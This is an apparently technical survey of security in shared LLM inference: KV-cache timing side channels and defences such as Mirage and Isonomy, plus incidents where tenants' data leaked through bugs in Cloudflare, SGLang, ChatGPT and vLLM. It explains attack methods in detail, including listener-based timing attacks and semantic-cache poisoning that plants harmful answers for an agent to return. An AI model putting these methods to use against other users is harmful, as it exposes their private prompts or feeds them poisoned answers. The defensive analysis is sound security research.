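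## Hiding cache hits while still sharing the cache

Separate caches protect users from one another but prevent reuse between them. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that reuse between different users ranged from 9% to 63% in three collections of prompts. Giving each user a separate cache increased the time to first token by 2% to 9% for a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8% to 39% for a 70-billion-parameter one.

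Several research groups have therefore tried to keep one cache for all tenants and hide the hits. To achieve full noninterference, a defence must slow down the reply to an attacker's guess and also keep hits from affecting anything the attacker can observe afterwards, including the timing of later requests, error messages, reported token counts and the attacker's bill.

### Sharing only harmless text

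SafeKV, built by Chu and colleagues, treats every new cache block as private and checks it in the background. Fixed rules catch formats such as email addresses and phone numbers, a small language model looks for less obvious personal information, and a large model decides the uncertain cases. Blocks that pass become available to all tenants. If requests for a shared block later look like an attacker's guesses, SafeKV makes the block private again. Chu and colleagues report that SafeKV has up to 40.58% less time-to-first-token overhead than full isolation and up to 2.66 times the throughput.

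CachePrune, a 2026 system, also shares only text that it classifies as non-sensitive. Sun and Xiao report in *Where the Savings Go* that its strictest setting shares only fixed system prompts and retrieved documents.

Even a perfect detector would not prevent every leak, because harmless text can reveal something private about the person who used it. For example, a cache hit on a public article about a disease suggests that someone recently asked about that disease. Sun and Xiao tested this on an assistant that looked up answers in 48 Wikipedia articles, split into 429 passages. The attacker knew when the victim asked a question and had to identify which of four passages the question had retrieved. The attacker chose correctly 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% of the time at half capacity, compared with 25% for guessing.

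### Isolating text after suspicious reuse

*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) monitors how tenants use the cache instead of judging its contents. It records which tenant created each block. When another tenant reuses a block for the first time, it serves the hit as usual but flags the block, and later requests from other tenants can reuse the text only up to that point. This interrupts an attacker extending a guess piece by piece. The researchers report up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than with a separate cache for each user.

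CacheSolidarity turns this protection on only when hits and misses are easy to tell apart. Pennas and colleagues found that the difference in time to first token between them grows with longer shared text and larger models, and shrinks with heavier load and faster GPUs.

An attacker needs only the first cache hit to learn whether someone has sent a particular text, and CacheSolidarity does not hide that hit. Sun and Xiao detected it with an advantage of about 0.98. CacheSolidarity's flags also created a new signal, because a flag left by the victim's request changes how much of a later request hits the cache. They detected this change with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98. Before testing, they fixed a bug that left old flags on reused blocks. They kept the protection on throughout because the public code lacks the part that switches it on.

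### Holding back the answer

The server can also use the cached text but delay the reply until a miss would have produced it. The GPU still avoids the repeated work and can serve other requests in the meantime. Chu and colleagues object that the time for a miss varies widely, so hits might have to wait about as long as the slowest misses. Caching can shorten the time to first token by up to 73%, and the delay would remove most of that gain.

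Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, reduce this loss by delaying replies only after a user starts to behave like an attacker. Someone who is guessing a secret has to try many different continuations of the same opening text. Mirage therefore keeps a score $S$ for each sensitive opening and each user. The score fades over time and rises by 1, in the default setting, when the user sends a continuation that Mirage has not seen before:

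$$S_{\text{new}} = 0.995^{\,t}\, S_{\text{old}} + 1$$

Here $t$ is the time in seconds since the last update. The first continuation raises the score to 1, and its reply leaves without delay. A second one straight afterwards raises it to 2, above the threshold of 1, and Mirage starts delaying replies. The score then takes

$$\frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln 0.995} \approx 138 \text{ seconds}$$

without new guesses to fall back to the threshold. During that time, Mirage holds the first token until roughly the 97th percentile of recent misses, plus a small margin. It delays the rest of the answer by the same amount, so the gaps between tokens stay natural.

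On three models, Mirage reduced the success rate of an attack that measures the time to first token from as much as 92.4% to at most 0.2%. It also stopped every attempt at an attack based on the order of replies, which had succeeded in 68% to 82% of cases. A user's first request for a sensitive text took 150 ms, almost the same as without a defence, while requests during an attack took 418 ms. At high load, the server handled about 1.6 times as many requests with Mirage as with separate caches.

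Yan and Zhang accept the undelayed first guess because one guess rarely reveals an unknown text. If the secret contains $H$ bits of information and each reply reveals at most $C$ bits, an attacker who wants to recover it reliably needs at least

$$k \ge \frac{H}{C}$$

guesses. From their own attack on delayed replies, they estimate $C$ at about 0.06 bits. A secret with 1,024 equally likely values contains 10 bits, so recovering it would take at least 167 guesses at that rate, and the victim's text might leave the cache first. A later attack that used the timing of the entire answer did somewhat better on one model. It scored 0.60 to 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

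This argument does not apply to a text that the attacker already has, such as a leaked document. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, replayed Mirage's delays on recordings from their own servers. The first guess gave an advantage of 0.24, close to the 0.25 they measured without a defence, and they detected no leak from later guesses. Mirage also keeps a separate score for each logged-in user, so an attacker with ten accounts gets ten undelayed guesses.

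### Following the saved time

The defences described so far concern the request that hits the cache. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao examined the requests waiting behind it. A serving engine does not normally sit idle while requests are waiting, so if a hit lets it skip some work, it starts the next request earlier, and then the one after that.

They tested this on an idle vLLM server with one NVIDIA L40S GPU and an 8-billion-parameter model. When a request hit 1,024 cached tokens, each of the 16 unrelated requests behind it finished earlier by the full time saved, 68 to 69 ms. An attacker can therefore send a guess, ignore the reply, and time unrelated requests of its own, called listeners, sent after the guess.

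The engine works in steps, which makes even a small hit visible. On this server, each step had room for 2,048 tokens. Suppose the attacker's guess consists of 16 tokens that may be in the cache and 1,000 new ones, and the listener behind it has 1,048 tokens. After a hit, the engine has to process

$$1{,}000 + 1{,}048 = 2{,}048$$

tokens, which exactly fill one step. After a miss, it has to process

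$$16 + 1{,}000 + 1{,}048 = 2{,}064$$

and the last 16 tokens of the listener have to wait for the next step, which takes about 156 ms. In a test with four requests arranged this way, the listener's first token arrived after about 153 ms if the guess was in the cache and after 304 to 309 ms if it was not. The advantage was 0.985 to 0.989. In a similar test with a 16-token hit, the timing of the guess itself gave an advantage of only 0.07.

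On a busy server, other tenants' requests take up part of each step, so the attacker counts steps instead of measuring delays. It sends many short listener requests before and after the guess, each for one token. Listeners that finish in the same step get their replies together, so the attacker can see how many of its own tokens fitted into each step. If the guess misses the cache, the extra work comes between the two groups of listeners and changes where the later steps begin. The complete test took 20 requests for a text of 4,096 tokens, 52 for 1,024 and 176 for 256.

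The attacker sends these requests in a short burst so that few others arrive among them. If other requests arrive at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per second, the chance that none arrives within $w$ seconds is $e^{-\lambda w}$. At half of the server's capacity, which was 2.27 requests per second, a test for 1,024 tokens could finish in about 0.098 seconds. The chance of no interruption was then

$$e^{-2.27 \times 0.098} \approx 0.80$$

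An interruption does not usually spoil the result. If a provider enforces its rate limits second by second, the attacker would need a limit of about 3,000 requests per minute to send such a burst from one account, or could spread it over a few accounts.

Sun and Xiao used recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure service as the other tenants' requests. At loads up to half capacity, a single test detected texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens with an advantage of 0.98 to 1.00. These figures come from the second and third runs, for which the researchers added extra tokens to the end of the attacker's burst to keep the last step full. In the first run, without them, the advantage for 256 tokens fell to as little as 0.50.

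For 1,024 tokens, the timing of the guess itself gave an advantage of at most 0.19 at a quarter and half of capacity. A system like CacheSolidarity, which relaxes its protection when that timing no longer reveals hits, might therefore relax it too early.

The attack was weaker on several servers and on GPUs that process more tokens per step:

| Setting, at a quarter to half of capacity | Advantage for 1,024 tokens | Advantage for 4,096 tokens |
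|---|---|---|
| One server | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Two servers, requests sent to the one that has their text | 0.87 to 0.88 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Four servers, requests sent to the one that has their text | 0.60 to 0.71 | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| Four servers taking turns, one guess in total | 0.02 to 0.11 | Not reported |
| Four servers taking turns, one guess for each | 0.34 to 0.41 | 0.62 to 0.74 |
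| Two servers with room for 8,192 tokens per step | 0.14 to 0.45 | 0.75 to 0.90 |

On one server at three-quarters of capacity, the advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, largely because the victim's text had often left the cache before the test. Short texts are hard to detect on a busy server because the attacker needs more listeners, and shorter ones. Sun and Xiao's listeners could reliably detect hits of about 144 tokens or more. Sun and Xiao did not test a commercial service, and the attack checks for a known text rather than recovering an unknown one.

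### How often a positive result is right

An attacker who tests many candidates can get more false alarms than correct hits, even with an advantage close to 1. In tests at up to half capacity, the attack reported a hit for 732 of 733 texts that were in the cache and for 1 of 782 that were not. One false alarm is too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, but Sun and Xiao put it below 0.61% with 95% confidence.

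Suppose the attacker tests 10,000 candidates and 1 in 100 is in the cache. The test finds nearly all 100 of these. At the highest plausible error rate, it also gives

$$0.0061 \times 9{,}900 \approx 60$$

false alarms, so a positive result is right in about 100 of 160 cases, or 62%. If only 1 candidate in 1,000 is in the cache, there are 10 correct results and about 61 false alarms, and a positive result is right only 14% of the time. At the false-alarm rate in the experiment, the two figures would be about 89% and 44%.

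The test was less reliable when requests passed through an encrypting proxy, as they usually do on a public service. The false-alarm rate rose to between 2.5% and 2.9%, for reasons the researchers did not identify. At that rate, if 1 in 100 candidate texts were in the cache, fewer than 30% of positive results would be correct. The attack is therefore more useful for checking a short list of likely texts, such as one company's documents, than for searching through thousands of guesses.

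### Random delays

If only the reply to the guess were disguised to look exactly as it would after a miss, listeners would still detect the hit with an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on both vLLM and SGLang.

Adding random delays to every reply affects the listeners too, but the delays have to be much longer than earlier work assumed. KVGov, a defence from 2026, adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 20 ms. Its evaluation was a simulation in which a hit took 5 ms and a miss 50 ms. A listener can move by an entire step, however, and the attacker can average over several of them. With $k$ listeners before the guess and $k$ after it, a shift of $s$ and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the attacker's advantage is at least

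$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt{2\sigma^2/k}}\right) - 1$$

if the engine's own variation is negligible. $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. For a shift of 156 ms and one listener on each side,

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{156}{2\sqrt{2 \times 20^2}}\right) - 1 \approx 2\,\Phi(2.76) - 1 \approx 0.994$$

In tests with a different kind of random delay, Sun and Xiao had to delay each reply by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, or 9 to 16 times the shift, to bring the advantage down to 0.1.

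Releasing replies only at fixed times has a similar weakness. An attacker can time a listener to be ready just after a release time if the guess misses. A hit makes it ready sooner, so it is released at that time instead of the next one.

### Why a benefit to tenants is also a leak

Sun and Xiao prove a general limit on how much tenants can gain from each other's text. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest advantage a defence leaves an attacker who is testing for one text, and suppose $k$ other accounts have sent or stored that text.

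Imagine replacing the text with random words in the requests of one of these accounts. If the defence keeps its promise, the probability of anything another tenant might observe changes by at most $\varepsilon$. Replacing it in a second account's requests adds at most another $\varepsilon$. After all $k$ replacements, the total change is at most $k\varepsilon$, and no other account's copy remains from which the tenant could benefit. If $R$ is the difference between the best and worst outcome for the tenant, then on average

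$$\text{gain from the shared text} \le R\,k\,\varepsilon$$

For example, suppose replies time out after 10 seconds, so that $R = 10$ seconds. If 20 other accounts have sent the text and the attacker's advantage is at most 0.001, sharing can make a tenant's replies faster by at most

$$10 \times 20 \times 0.001 = 0.2 \text{ seconds}$$

on average. If the advantage is zero, the tenant gains nothing. The same applies to price, because a tenant can see a discount for cached text on its bill. Only the provider can then keep the savings.

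The proof covers any method of scheduling, routing or delaying requests, and it makes no assumption about how the provider uses customers' identities. However, it covers only tenants within the rate limits that apply to the attacker. It also requires that the content of one account's answers does not affect the length or timing of its later requests, since such an effect could reveal secrets even with separate caches.

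The limit is much stricter for rare text than for common text. At an advantage of 0.001, it has no effect once 1,000 other accounts have sent the same text. The theorem therefore does not rule out a defence that shares very popular instructions and reveals almost nothing about any one user, but it does not provide one.

### Zero leakage in lockstep

A shared cache can leak nothing if tenants give up the benefit of hits on each other's text. In Sun and Xiao's construction, the engine runs in step with a simulated copy of its scheduler. The copy treats every hit on another tenant's text as a miss and computes what each step would contain and when it would end, without running the model. The real engine processes the same batches but skips any work it finds in the cache, then holds every token, error message, usage count and bill until the release time computed by the copy. The copy never checks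 whether one tenant's text matches another's, so its schedule is the same with or without a hit.

The proof requires several conditions:

- The service runs on one server.
- Each real step always finishes within a time limit fixed in advance.
- The engine releases results at exactly the planned time.
- An answer depends only on its own request. This requires batch-invariant kernels, whose results do not vary with the other requests in a batch, and vLLM 0.26 lacks them.

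Even small timing deviations can reveal cache hits. In a test of the GPU calculations alone, Sun and Xiao added a 2% safety margin to each step and could still detect hits with an advantage of 0.55. The GPU ran faster after the idle time left by a hit, so it missed fewer deadlines.

The safety margins also cost capacity. The provider does not know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, so it has to allow for the slowest plausible case in every step that could contain a hit, whether or not one occurs. If the uncertainty is 0.13% of a 156 ms step, each such step loses about 0.2 ms. A hit on 1,024 tokens saves 68 ms once. When every step might contain a hit, the pauses use up that saving after

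$$\frac{68}{0.2} = 340 \text{ steps}$$

or about 50 seconds. With a less precise model of step times, where the uncertainty is 16%, they use it up in 0.4 seconds. More hits make this a better bargain, but the saved time is available only for uses that never delay a reply, such as reducing power consumption.

Sun and Xiao prove that a system cannot avoid some overhead of this kind if it can only pause work or hold back replies and does not know the exact step times. They recommend separate salts for most services that need isolation, and lockstep only where saving energy matters more than capacity.

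### Isonomy and Mirage

Isonomy, which Sun and Xiao presented the same month, assumes a service so large that customers cannot detect each other's work. A listener has to run close behind the guess on the same server to notice a hit. If the assumption holds, hiding the timing of the request that hits may be enough.

They checked this assumption on the commercial services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In each trial, one request contained either 64 tokens or a new prompt of about 98,000 to 131,000 tokens, and they tried to tell which from the timing of other requests sent at almost the same moment. A long prompt should be easier to detect than the cache hits they wanted to hide, because it adds more work than those hits would save. The request's own timing revealed which it was, with an advantage of 0.79 to 1.00. Using the timing of a single other request, the estimated advantage was about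 zero, with upper bounds of 0.019 to 0.037.

If one request can reveal the presence of a hit or a miss with an advantage of at most 0.037, then it can distinguish between the two with at most

$$2 \times 0.037 = 0.074$$

because the difference between a hit and a miss cannot exceed the sum of their differences from no request at all. This requires that a hit be no easier to notice than the long prompt.

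Isonomy treats every request as private by default and delays cache hits on text from other requests. To set the delay, it first works out which server would have handled the request if the text had not been cached. Routers normally send a request to the server that already has its text, and that server may have a different queue, so a delay based on the wrong server can reveal the hit. In a test where a second server had just rejoined the service, the researchers detected no attacker advantage with this calculation enabled, but an advantage of about 0.4 with it disabled.

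Isonomy then sets the release time in one of two ways. In prediction mode, it estimates when a miss would have finished and adds a random margin. In execution mode, it reserves the time slots the skipped work would have used and fills them with other requests' work or, if nothing suitable is waiting, with meaningless tokens. The table gives average throughput on two servers as a share of throughput under unprotected sharing.

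| Workload | Separate cache for each account | Prediction mode | Execution mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly reuse within accounts | 94.5% | 98.4% | 48.0% |
| More reuse between accounts | 80.2% | 97.7% | 51.8% |

Prediction mode can outperform separate caches even though it isolates each request, because the GPU still skips the cached computation. In the first workload, it delayed hits by 340 ms on average and misses by 19 ms. Execution mode is slower because 39% of the tokens it processed in that workload were filler.

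Neither mode revealed hits to users who timed their own requests. For hits of 7,168 tokens, the estimated advantage was within 0.006 of zero, based on thousands of tests. The highest estimate was 0.07, for hits of 16,384 tokens on eight servers, compared with 0.93 for unprotected sharing. The 0.07 estimate came from only about 230 tests each of hits and misses, so an advantage of up to 0.175 remained plausible.

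Isonomy is consistent with the theorem about shared benefits because it is designed for a weaker kind of security. The theorem covers the worst case, including an idle server where the attacker's listeners run directly behind the guess. Isonomy's prediction mode lets those listeners move forward after a hit. Tenants get no faster reply and no discount for their own hits on other people's text, but they do benefit from shorter queues, which count as a leak under the theorem. Sun and Xiao argue that on a large service this leak is too small for a customer to measure.

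Mirage also falls short of the security that the theorem considers, but for a different reason. It does not delay the reply to each user's first guess, so an attacker who already has the right text can detect a hit. The theorem therefore allows tenants to benefit, and ordinary users do keep the faster replies. Once Mirage starts delaying replies, it hides the time of each one and shuffles the order of replies to guesses with the same opening. Neither measure hides the time that listeners gain, because listeners contain unrelated text. Yan and Zhang's argument depends on how many guesses it takes to recover an unknown text. The listener attack does not refute it, since that attack only tests for known texts.

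The evidence for Isonomy's assumption applies only to the services, routes and times that the researchers tested. They could not choose which server handled their requests, so their listeners may rarely have shared a server with the long prompt. Attackers can also combine several listeners. Using the median timing of 16 listeners, the researchers found no effect in the repeated tests but could not rule out an advantage of about 0.05. A company that runs a model on one or two servers cannot rely on these results, because its setup is much closer to those where the listener attack worked.

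## Other users' data in the answer

In contamination, the answer itself contains another tenant's data, whereas timing a shared cache only lets an attacker infer what other tenants sent. The best-documented cases began when the system rejected a request, or the user cancelled it, and another component continued as if the request were still running.

### A prompt too long for its memory

On August 27, 2026, Cloudflare launched GLM-5.3 on Workers AI, its service for running open models on its own GPUs. The model's context window, the longest text it accepts in one request, was 1,048,576 tokens. Prefill and decode ran on separate machines, and the KV cache on the prefill machines had room for only 681,280 tokens, about 65% of the window. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* describes how the company compresses both the weights and the KV cache to fit the GLM and Kimi models in GPU memory.

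SGLang should have refused any prompt that exceeded the prefill cache. Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026) and Cornelißen both summarise Cloudflare's explanation of what happened instead:

1. A customer sent a prompt of more than 681,280 tokens, and the decode machine reserved enough memory pages (blocks of the KV cache) for all of it.
2. SGLang marked the request as rejected and replaced the prompt with a one-token placeholder.
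3. A later check looked at whether the request had finished, but not at whether SGLang had rejected it, so the request continued.
4. The prefill machine processed the placeholder and wrote a single page.
5. The decode machine read all the reserved pages. The rest still held residual data from other customers' recent requests.
6. The customer received a fluent answer with status code 200, which means success.

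If a page holds 64 tokens, for example, a prompt of 700,000 tokens needs 10,938 pages. The prefill machine writes only one of them, and the decode machine reads that page plus 10,937 pages of leftover data.

The leftovers affected the answer because attention averages whatever value vectors are in a request's pages, regardless of whose text produced them. The model therefore continued a text made of fragments of other users' prompts. The customer's own prompt contributed nothing because the placeholder had replaced it.

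### Why the tests missed it

Cloudflare knew before the launch that the prefill cache was smaller than the context window, but assumed that SGLang would return an error for prompts too long for the cache. Its tests checked status codes and output streaming but not whether the answers were correct, so an answer containing another user's data could pass.

Checking the content of the model's answers would probably have exposed the fault immediately. A model that has received only a placeholder cannot report a fact that a tester hid in a 700,000-token prompt.

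On July 6, 52 days before the launch, another SGLang user had already reported that aborted prefill requests made the decode machine generate garbage. The user described this as nonsense output, not a data leak. The two can be hard to tell apart, particularly on a test server, where the old pages may contain only the tester's own text. But if an engine doesn't erase its memory, any bug that makes it read the wrong page can expose someone's data, so unexplained nonsense deserves a security investigation.

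### What the 155 answers show about misuse

Gadi Evron, a researcher at the security company Knostic, reported the leak late on September 8 through Cloudflare's bug bounty programme. The next day, Cloudflare declared an incident and reproduced the leak within 25 minutes. It withdrew the model from public use at 14:00 UTC, corrected the configuration, installed a patched engine and made the model public again at 19:40.

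The company found 155 affected answers, all to prompts longer than 681,280 tokens, and no leak in any other model. The number of customers whose data leaked can't be determined from this count, because one answer could draw on pages left over from many earlier requests, and the same pages could influence several answers.

Cloudflare found no evidence of deliberate exploitation, and the affected requests looked like ordinary use of long prompts. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because an attack would have required only a very long prompt and would have looked much the same in the logs. The attacker could not have chosen a victim, though, and would have received whatever was in the pages.

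Affected customers had little chance of finding out at the time. The public status page described the incident as "increased errors" and did not mention data exposure. Cloudflare published its full account on October 26, 47 days after the fix. Neither Digital Matters nor Cornelißen found any statement in that account that Cloudflare had notified the people affected.

Cloudflare enlarged the prefill cache to about 2.04 million tokens, nearly twice the context window. SGLang now rejects overlong prompts before any data moves between machines. Cloudflare also compares cache size with context length before each deployment and has added protection against timing errors when memory is transferred between machines. Cornelißen advises operators to repeat the size comparison whenever they change the weights, their compression or the way they divide the model among GPUs, since each affects how much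 room is left.

None of these measures erases old pages, although erasure would have kept this bug from revealing anything. A rough calculation suggests that it would be cheap. The 13-billion-parameter model described earlier stores about 800 KB per token, and an A100 can write roughly 1.5 TB per second, so overwriting one token's entry takes

$$\frac{800 \times 10^3}{1.5 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.5 \text{ microseconds}$$

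Processing a token during prefill takes at least

$$\frac{2 \times 13 \times 10^9}{312 \times 10^{12}} \approx 83 \text{ microseconds}$$

Erasure would therefore add around 0.6%. Neither operation reaches its peak speed in practice, but this estimate is consistent with the slowdown of less than 0.6% that Ibrahim and colleagues measured when they made llama.cpp clear its cache.

### Writes that arrive too late

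Erasing memory does not help if another user's data arrives after the memory has been reassigned. The SGLang team described this problem in *SGLang security update: improving request isolation*, published the same day as Cloudflare's account. Cornelißen summarises the post.

The problem arises because the machines exchange the KV cache through remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine write into another's memory without involving the other's processor. This is fast, but the decode machine's software does not inspect each write as it arrives. According to SGLang's *PD Disaggregation*, the decode machine by default reserves the destination memory before prefill has finished.

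Suppose Alice sends a long prompt and then closes her browser:

1. The decode machine has reserved pages for Alice's request, and the prefill machine knows their addresses.
2. Alice's request aborts, so the decode machine releases the pages and gives them to Bob's request.
3. The prefill machine is still transferring Alice's data and writes it to the old addresses.
4. The model reads Alice's keys and values as part of Bob's prompt.

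A "use-after-free" is a bug in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. The SGLang team calls this bug a "distributed use-after-free" because one machine releases the memory while another keeps writing to it.

At Cloudflare, only people who sent extremely long prompts received other customers' data, whereas a late write can affect a prompt of any length if the timing is unlucky. An attacker who cancelled many requests might get their own text into other people's answers, but to read another user's text they would have to wait for that user's request to abort.

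The fault affected default configurations from SGLang's 0.4 series, which began in early 2025, if they ran prefill and decode on separate servers and moved the cache with Mooncake, NIXL or MORI. These packages transfer data between machines. Single servers that did not transfer the cache were unaffected.

| SGLang version | Protection against late writes |
|---|---|
| Older release series | No fixes |
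| 0.5.19 and 0.5.20 | Temporary protection through special settings, which do not replace an update |
| 0.5.21 | On by default for Mooncake and NIXL |
| 0.5.22 (October 19, 2026) | Also covers MORI |
| 0.5.23 | Some remaining corrections |

Cloudflare recommends version 0.5.22 or later, but operators should upgrade past 0.5.22 because it still contains the flaw listed by OffSeq that lets an attacker run Python code in the engine.

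SGLang can also check the transferred data using a checksum, a short number computed from the data. The decode machine compares the checksum with the expected value, and a mismatch shows that the cache it received is not the one the prefill machine was supposed to send. This option is off by default because it adds work, and it does not yet support every model design. If the engine compares the checksum only once, on arrival, it will not detect a later write.

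Another approach is SGLang's setting that makes the decode machine wait until the prompt has been processed before it reserves memory and starts the transfer. This shortens the time in which a request can abort with a write under way, but a request can still abort during the transfer. The setting's stated purpose is to save memory on the decode machine. But the prefill machine then has to keep the data longer, and it can no longer send the first parts of a long prompt while computing the rest.

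The only complete remedy is for the decode machine to keep the pages out of use until it has confirmation that no more writes can arrive. This ties up memory whenever the other machine is slow to confirm or has failed.

SGLang now runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, according to LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026), although only some of them split prefill and decode. Version 1.0, released on December 4, introduced a rule that the engine should reject any explicit setting it cannot honour instead of changing or ignoring it. In the cases fixed so far, the engine refuses to start or returns an error to the client. The rule seems to cover a context window larger than the available cache, although LMSYS's example concerns a different setting.

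### Replies left in a shared connection

The ChatGPT leak of March 20, 2023 also began with cancelled requests, but it did not involve a GPU or the model. OpenAI explained the cause four days later in *March 20 ChatGPT outage*.

ChatGPT's servers kept frequently used account information in Redis, an in-memory database. They reached it through a pool of shared connections managed by redis-py, an open-source library. Each connection worked like two queues. A server put a request into one, took the response from the other, and returned the connection to the pool.

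If the server cancelled a request after sending the question, the next request on that connection received the leftover answer:

| Request on the connection | Reply it receives | Reply left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's lookup, cancelled | None | Alice's data |
| Bob's lookup | Alice's data | Bob's data |
| Carol's lookup | Bob's data | Carol's data |

A single cancellation could therefore misdirect several replies in a row. The leftover reply was usually the wrong type, which caused an error and exposed nothing. When the type matched, the server accepted the reply as valid.

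The bug exposed users' data on March 20 because OpenAI had changed its server software at 1 a.m. Pacific time, which greatly increased the number of cancellations. Some users saw the titles of other people's conversations and may have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and then found that payment information might also have leaked for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. That information included names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but no full card numbers.

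The 1.2% is the share whose data may have been visible. OpenAI believed that the number whose data someone else actually saw was extremely low. To see another person's data, a user had to open a subscription email sent to the wrong person, or visit the subscription page during those nine hours.

The first fix to redis-py, version 4.5.3, covered only commands sent in groups, and version 4.5.4 extended the protection to other commands. OpenAI also added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. That check is valuable because it doesn't depend on knowing how the wrong data got there. The system of Shi and colleagues applies the same idea to the KV cache by tracking the owner of each region of GPU memory. This is harder because a key or value vector is only a list of numbers, with no user name to compare.

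### Cache keys that match the wrong text

A cache can also return the wrong data when requests end normally. If two different texts have the same cache key (a collision), a request containing one text can receive the data stored for the other.

Collisions are unavoidable in principle. A vLLM block of 16 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 128,000, can have

$$128{,}000^{16} \approx 2^{271}$$

different contents, while the 64-bit hash that vLLM originally used has only $2^{64}$ values. Even so, accidents are very rare. With $n$ blocks in the cache, the chance that any two collide is about

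$$\frac{n^2}{2 \times 2^{64}}$$

or 1 in 37 million for a million blocks. The danger is that someone might construct a collision on purpose.

vLLM's developers disclosed such a weakness in February 2025 as CVE-2025-25183. The engine computed its keys with Python's built-in hash function, which is designed for speed and offers little resistance to deliberate collisions. Each chain of hashes started from Python's hash of the value "None". Until Python 3.12, that hash usually changed when the program restarted, but it then became a constant. An attacker who knew another tenant's prompt could compute its keys in advance, search for a different text with the same key and send that text first. The other tenant's request would then reuse the attacker's keys and values, and the model would answer as if the prompt contained the attacker's text.

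The developers rated the flaw as low severity. The attacker has to know the prompt already, find a usable collision and get the text into the cache first. The attack can change the victim's answer but does not reveal the victim's secrets. A widely used system prompt would be the most plausible target, since its text is often public and many requests depend on it.

Version 0.7.2 made the starting value unpredictable again. This helps less when several engines share a cache, because they need the same starting value to find each other's entries. vLLM later added SHA-256, a cryptographic hash with no known way to construct collisions, and then made it the default. When the developers introduced it, they estimated that hashing would take 100 to 200 nanoseconds per token, or about 6 milliseconds for a prompt of 50,000 tokens. A salt unknown to the attacker also prevents the attack, because the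 attacker can't calculate the victim's keys without it.

### Images with the same key

A strong hash does not help if the engine doesn't hash all the information that distinguishes two inputs. Models that accept images first turn each image into vectors, which engines cache to avoid repeating the work when the same image appears again. vLLM versions before 0.9.0 computed the cache key from an image's pixel data alone, without its dimensions. An image of 30 by 100 pixels and one of 100 by 30 therefore got the same key if they had the same pixel values in the same order, even though one might show a document and the other a meaningless pattern.

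SGLang had a similar flaw, CVE-2026-10775. According to the finder's report, VulDB's *Submit #831438*, the key omitted the shape and number format of the processed image data, the version of the software that prepared it, and the tenant it belonged to. The first three omissions can make different inputs look the same, and because the key also omitted the tenant, one customer's input could falsely match another's.

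The finder called the flaw cache poisoning, in which an attacker plants an entry for others to retrieve. OSV's *sgl-project SGLang Cache data_hash denial of service* (2026) instead classifies it as a denial-of-service flaw that requires local access to the machine and is difficult to exploit. The record covers versions up to 0.5.11 and still listed the fix as awaiting acceptance when it was last changed in July 2026.

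The more modest assessment seems right for most private images. To plant a wrong entry, an attacker has to know the victim's image almost exactly, and even then does not learn what the victim asked about it. Standard forms, logos and other images that many people submit are easier targets. The remedy is a key that includes everything that affects the result, plus the tenant's identity wherever accounts must not share entries.

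### Poisoned semantic caches

Semantic caches, which an attacker can also probe through timing, are much more prone to false matches because they are built to accept text that is merely similar. The cache turns each question into a vector. It returns a stored answer if the new question's vector $a$ and a stored question's vector $b$ point in nearly the same direction:

$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|} \ge \tau$$

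The left side is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and the operator sets the threshold $\tau$. At a threshold of 0.9, any question whose vector is within about 26 degrees of a stored question's vector receives the stored answer.

Some wrong matches happen without an attacker. In the GPTCache test by Song and colleagues, some questions matched a stored question about the same person but a different illness, so an ordinary user would have received an answer about the wrong illness.

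Raising the threshold reduces such errors but does not help when the answer depends on who is asking. If two customers of an online shop both ask "Where is my order?", their questions have a similarity of 1, and a cache that ignores the customer's identity gives the second customer the first one's delivery details.

An attacker can also create matches deliberately. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) presents CacheAttack, an automated method for writing questions whose vectors are close to another question's but which lead the model to a different, harmful answer. The cache stores that answer and later returns it to users who ask the legitimate question. In tests of answer hijacking, 86% of attempts produced a cache hit. The attack also worked across different embedding models, so an attacker may not need to know which one a service uses. In one case study, the target was a financial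 agent, where a wrong answer could lead to a wrong action.

A stronger hash cannot fix this, because a semantic cache must find the same entry despite small changes in wording. A cryptographic hash resists collisions because even the smallest change to the input produces an unrelated key, so it would miss those matches. Stricter matching protects against some engineered questions but also removes some of the hits that make the cache useful.

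Operators can instead give each user a separate semantic cache, so that planted answers reach only the attacker and a user's personal details are returned only to that user. A company can still share answers to general questions if it writes or reviews them itself and does not let users' requests add new ones. As with prefix caches, if the operator separates caches only by business customer, visitors to the same customer's public chatbot still share entries.

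## When one request changes another in the same batch

Requests can affect each other even when the engine keeps every tenant's data in the right place, because the model's arithmetic can depend on the whole batch. The number of requests can change how the GPU rounds its results. A large value in one request can make the values in another less precise. In some mixture-of-experts models, requests share a limited number of places in each sub-network, or expert, so one request can take a place that another would have used.

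### How batch size changes rounding

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds them one at a time, it gets 1,004 at each step and rounds this back to 1,000. If it adds them in pairs, it gets

$$(1{,}000 + 4) + (4 + 4) \approx 1{,}000 + 8 \approx 1{,}010$$

The exact sum is 1,012.

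GPUs switch between such orders depending on how much work they have. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel that adds up four numbers for each request. If there is only one request, the kernel splits the sum between two compute units so that neither is idle, then combines the halves. Four requests are enough to keep both units busy, so each unit adds up whole sums from start to finish. The same request can therefore get slightly different results in a batch of one and a batch of four.

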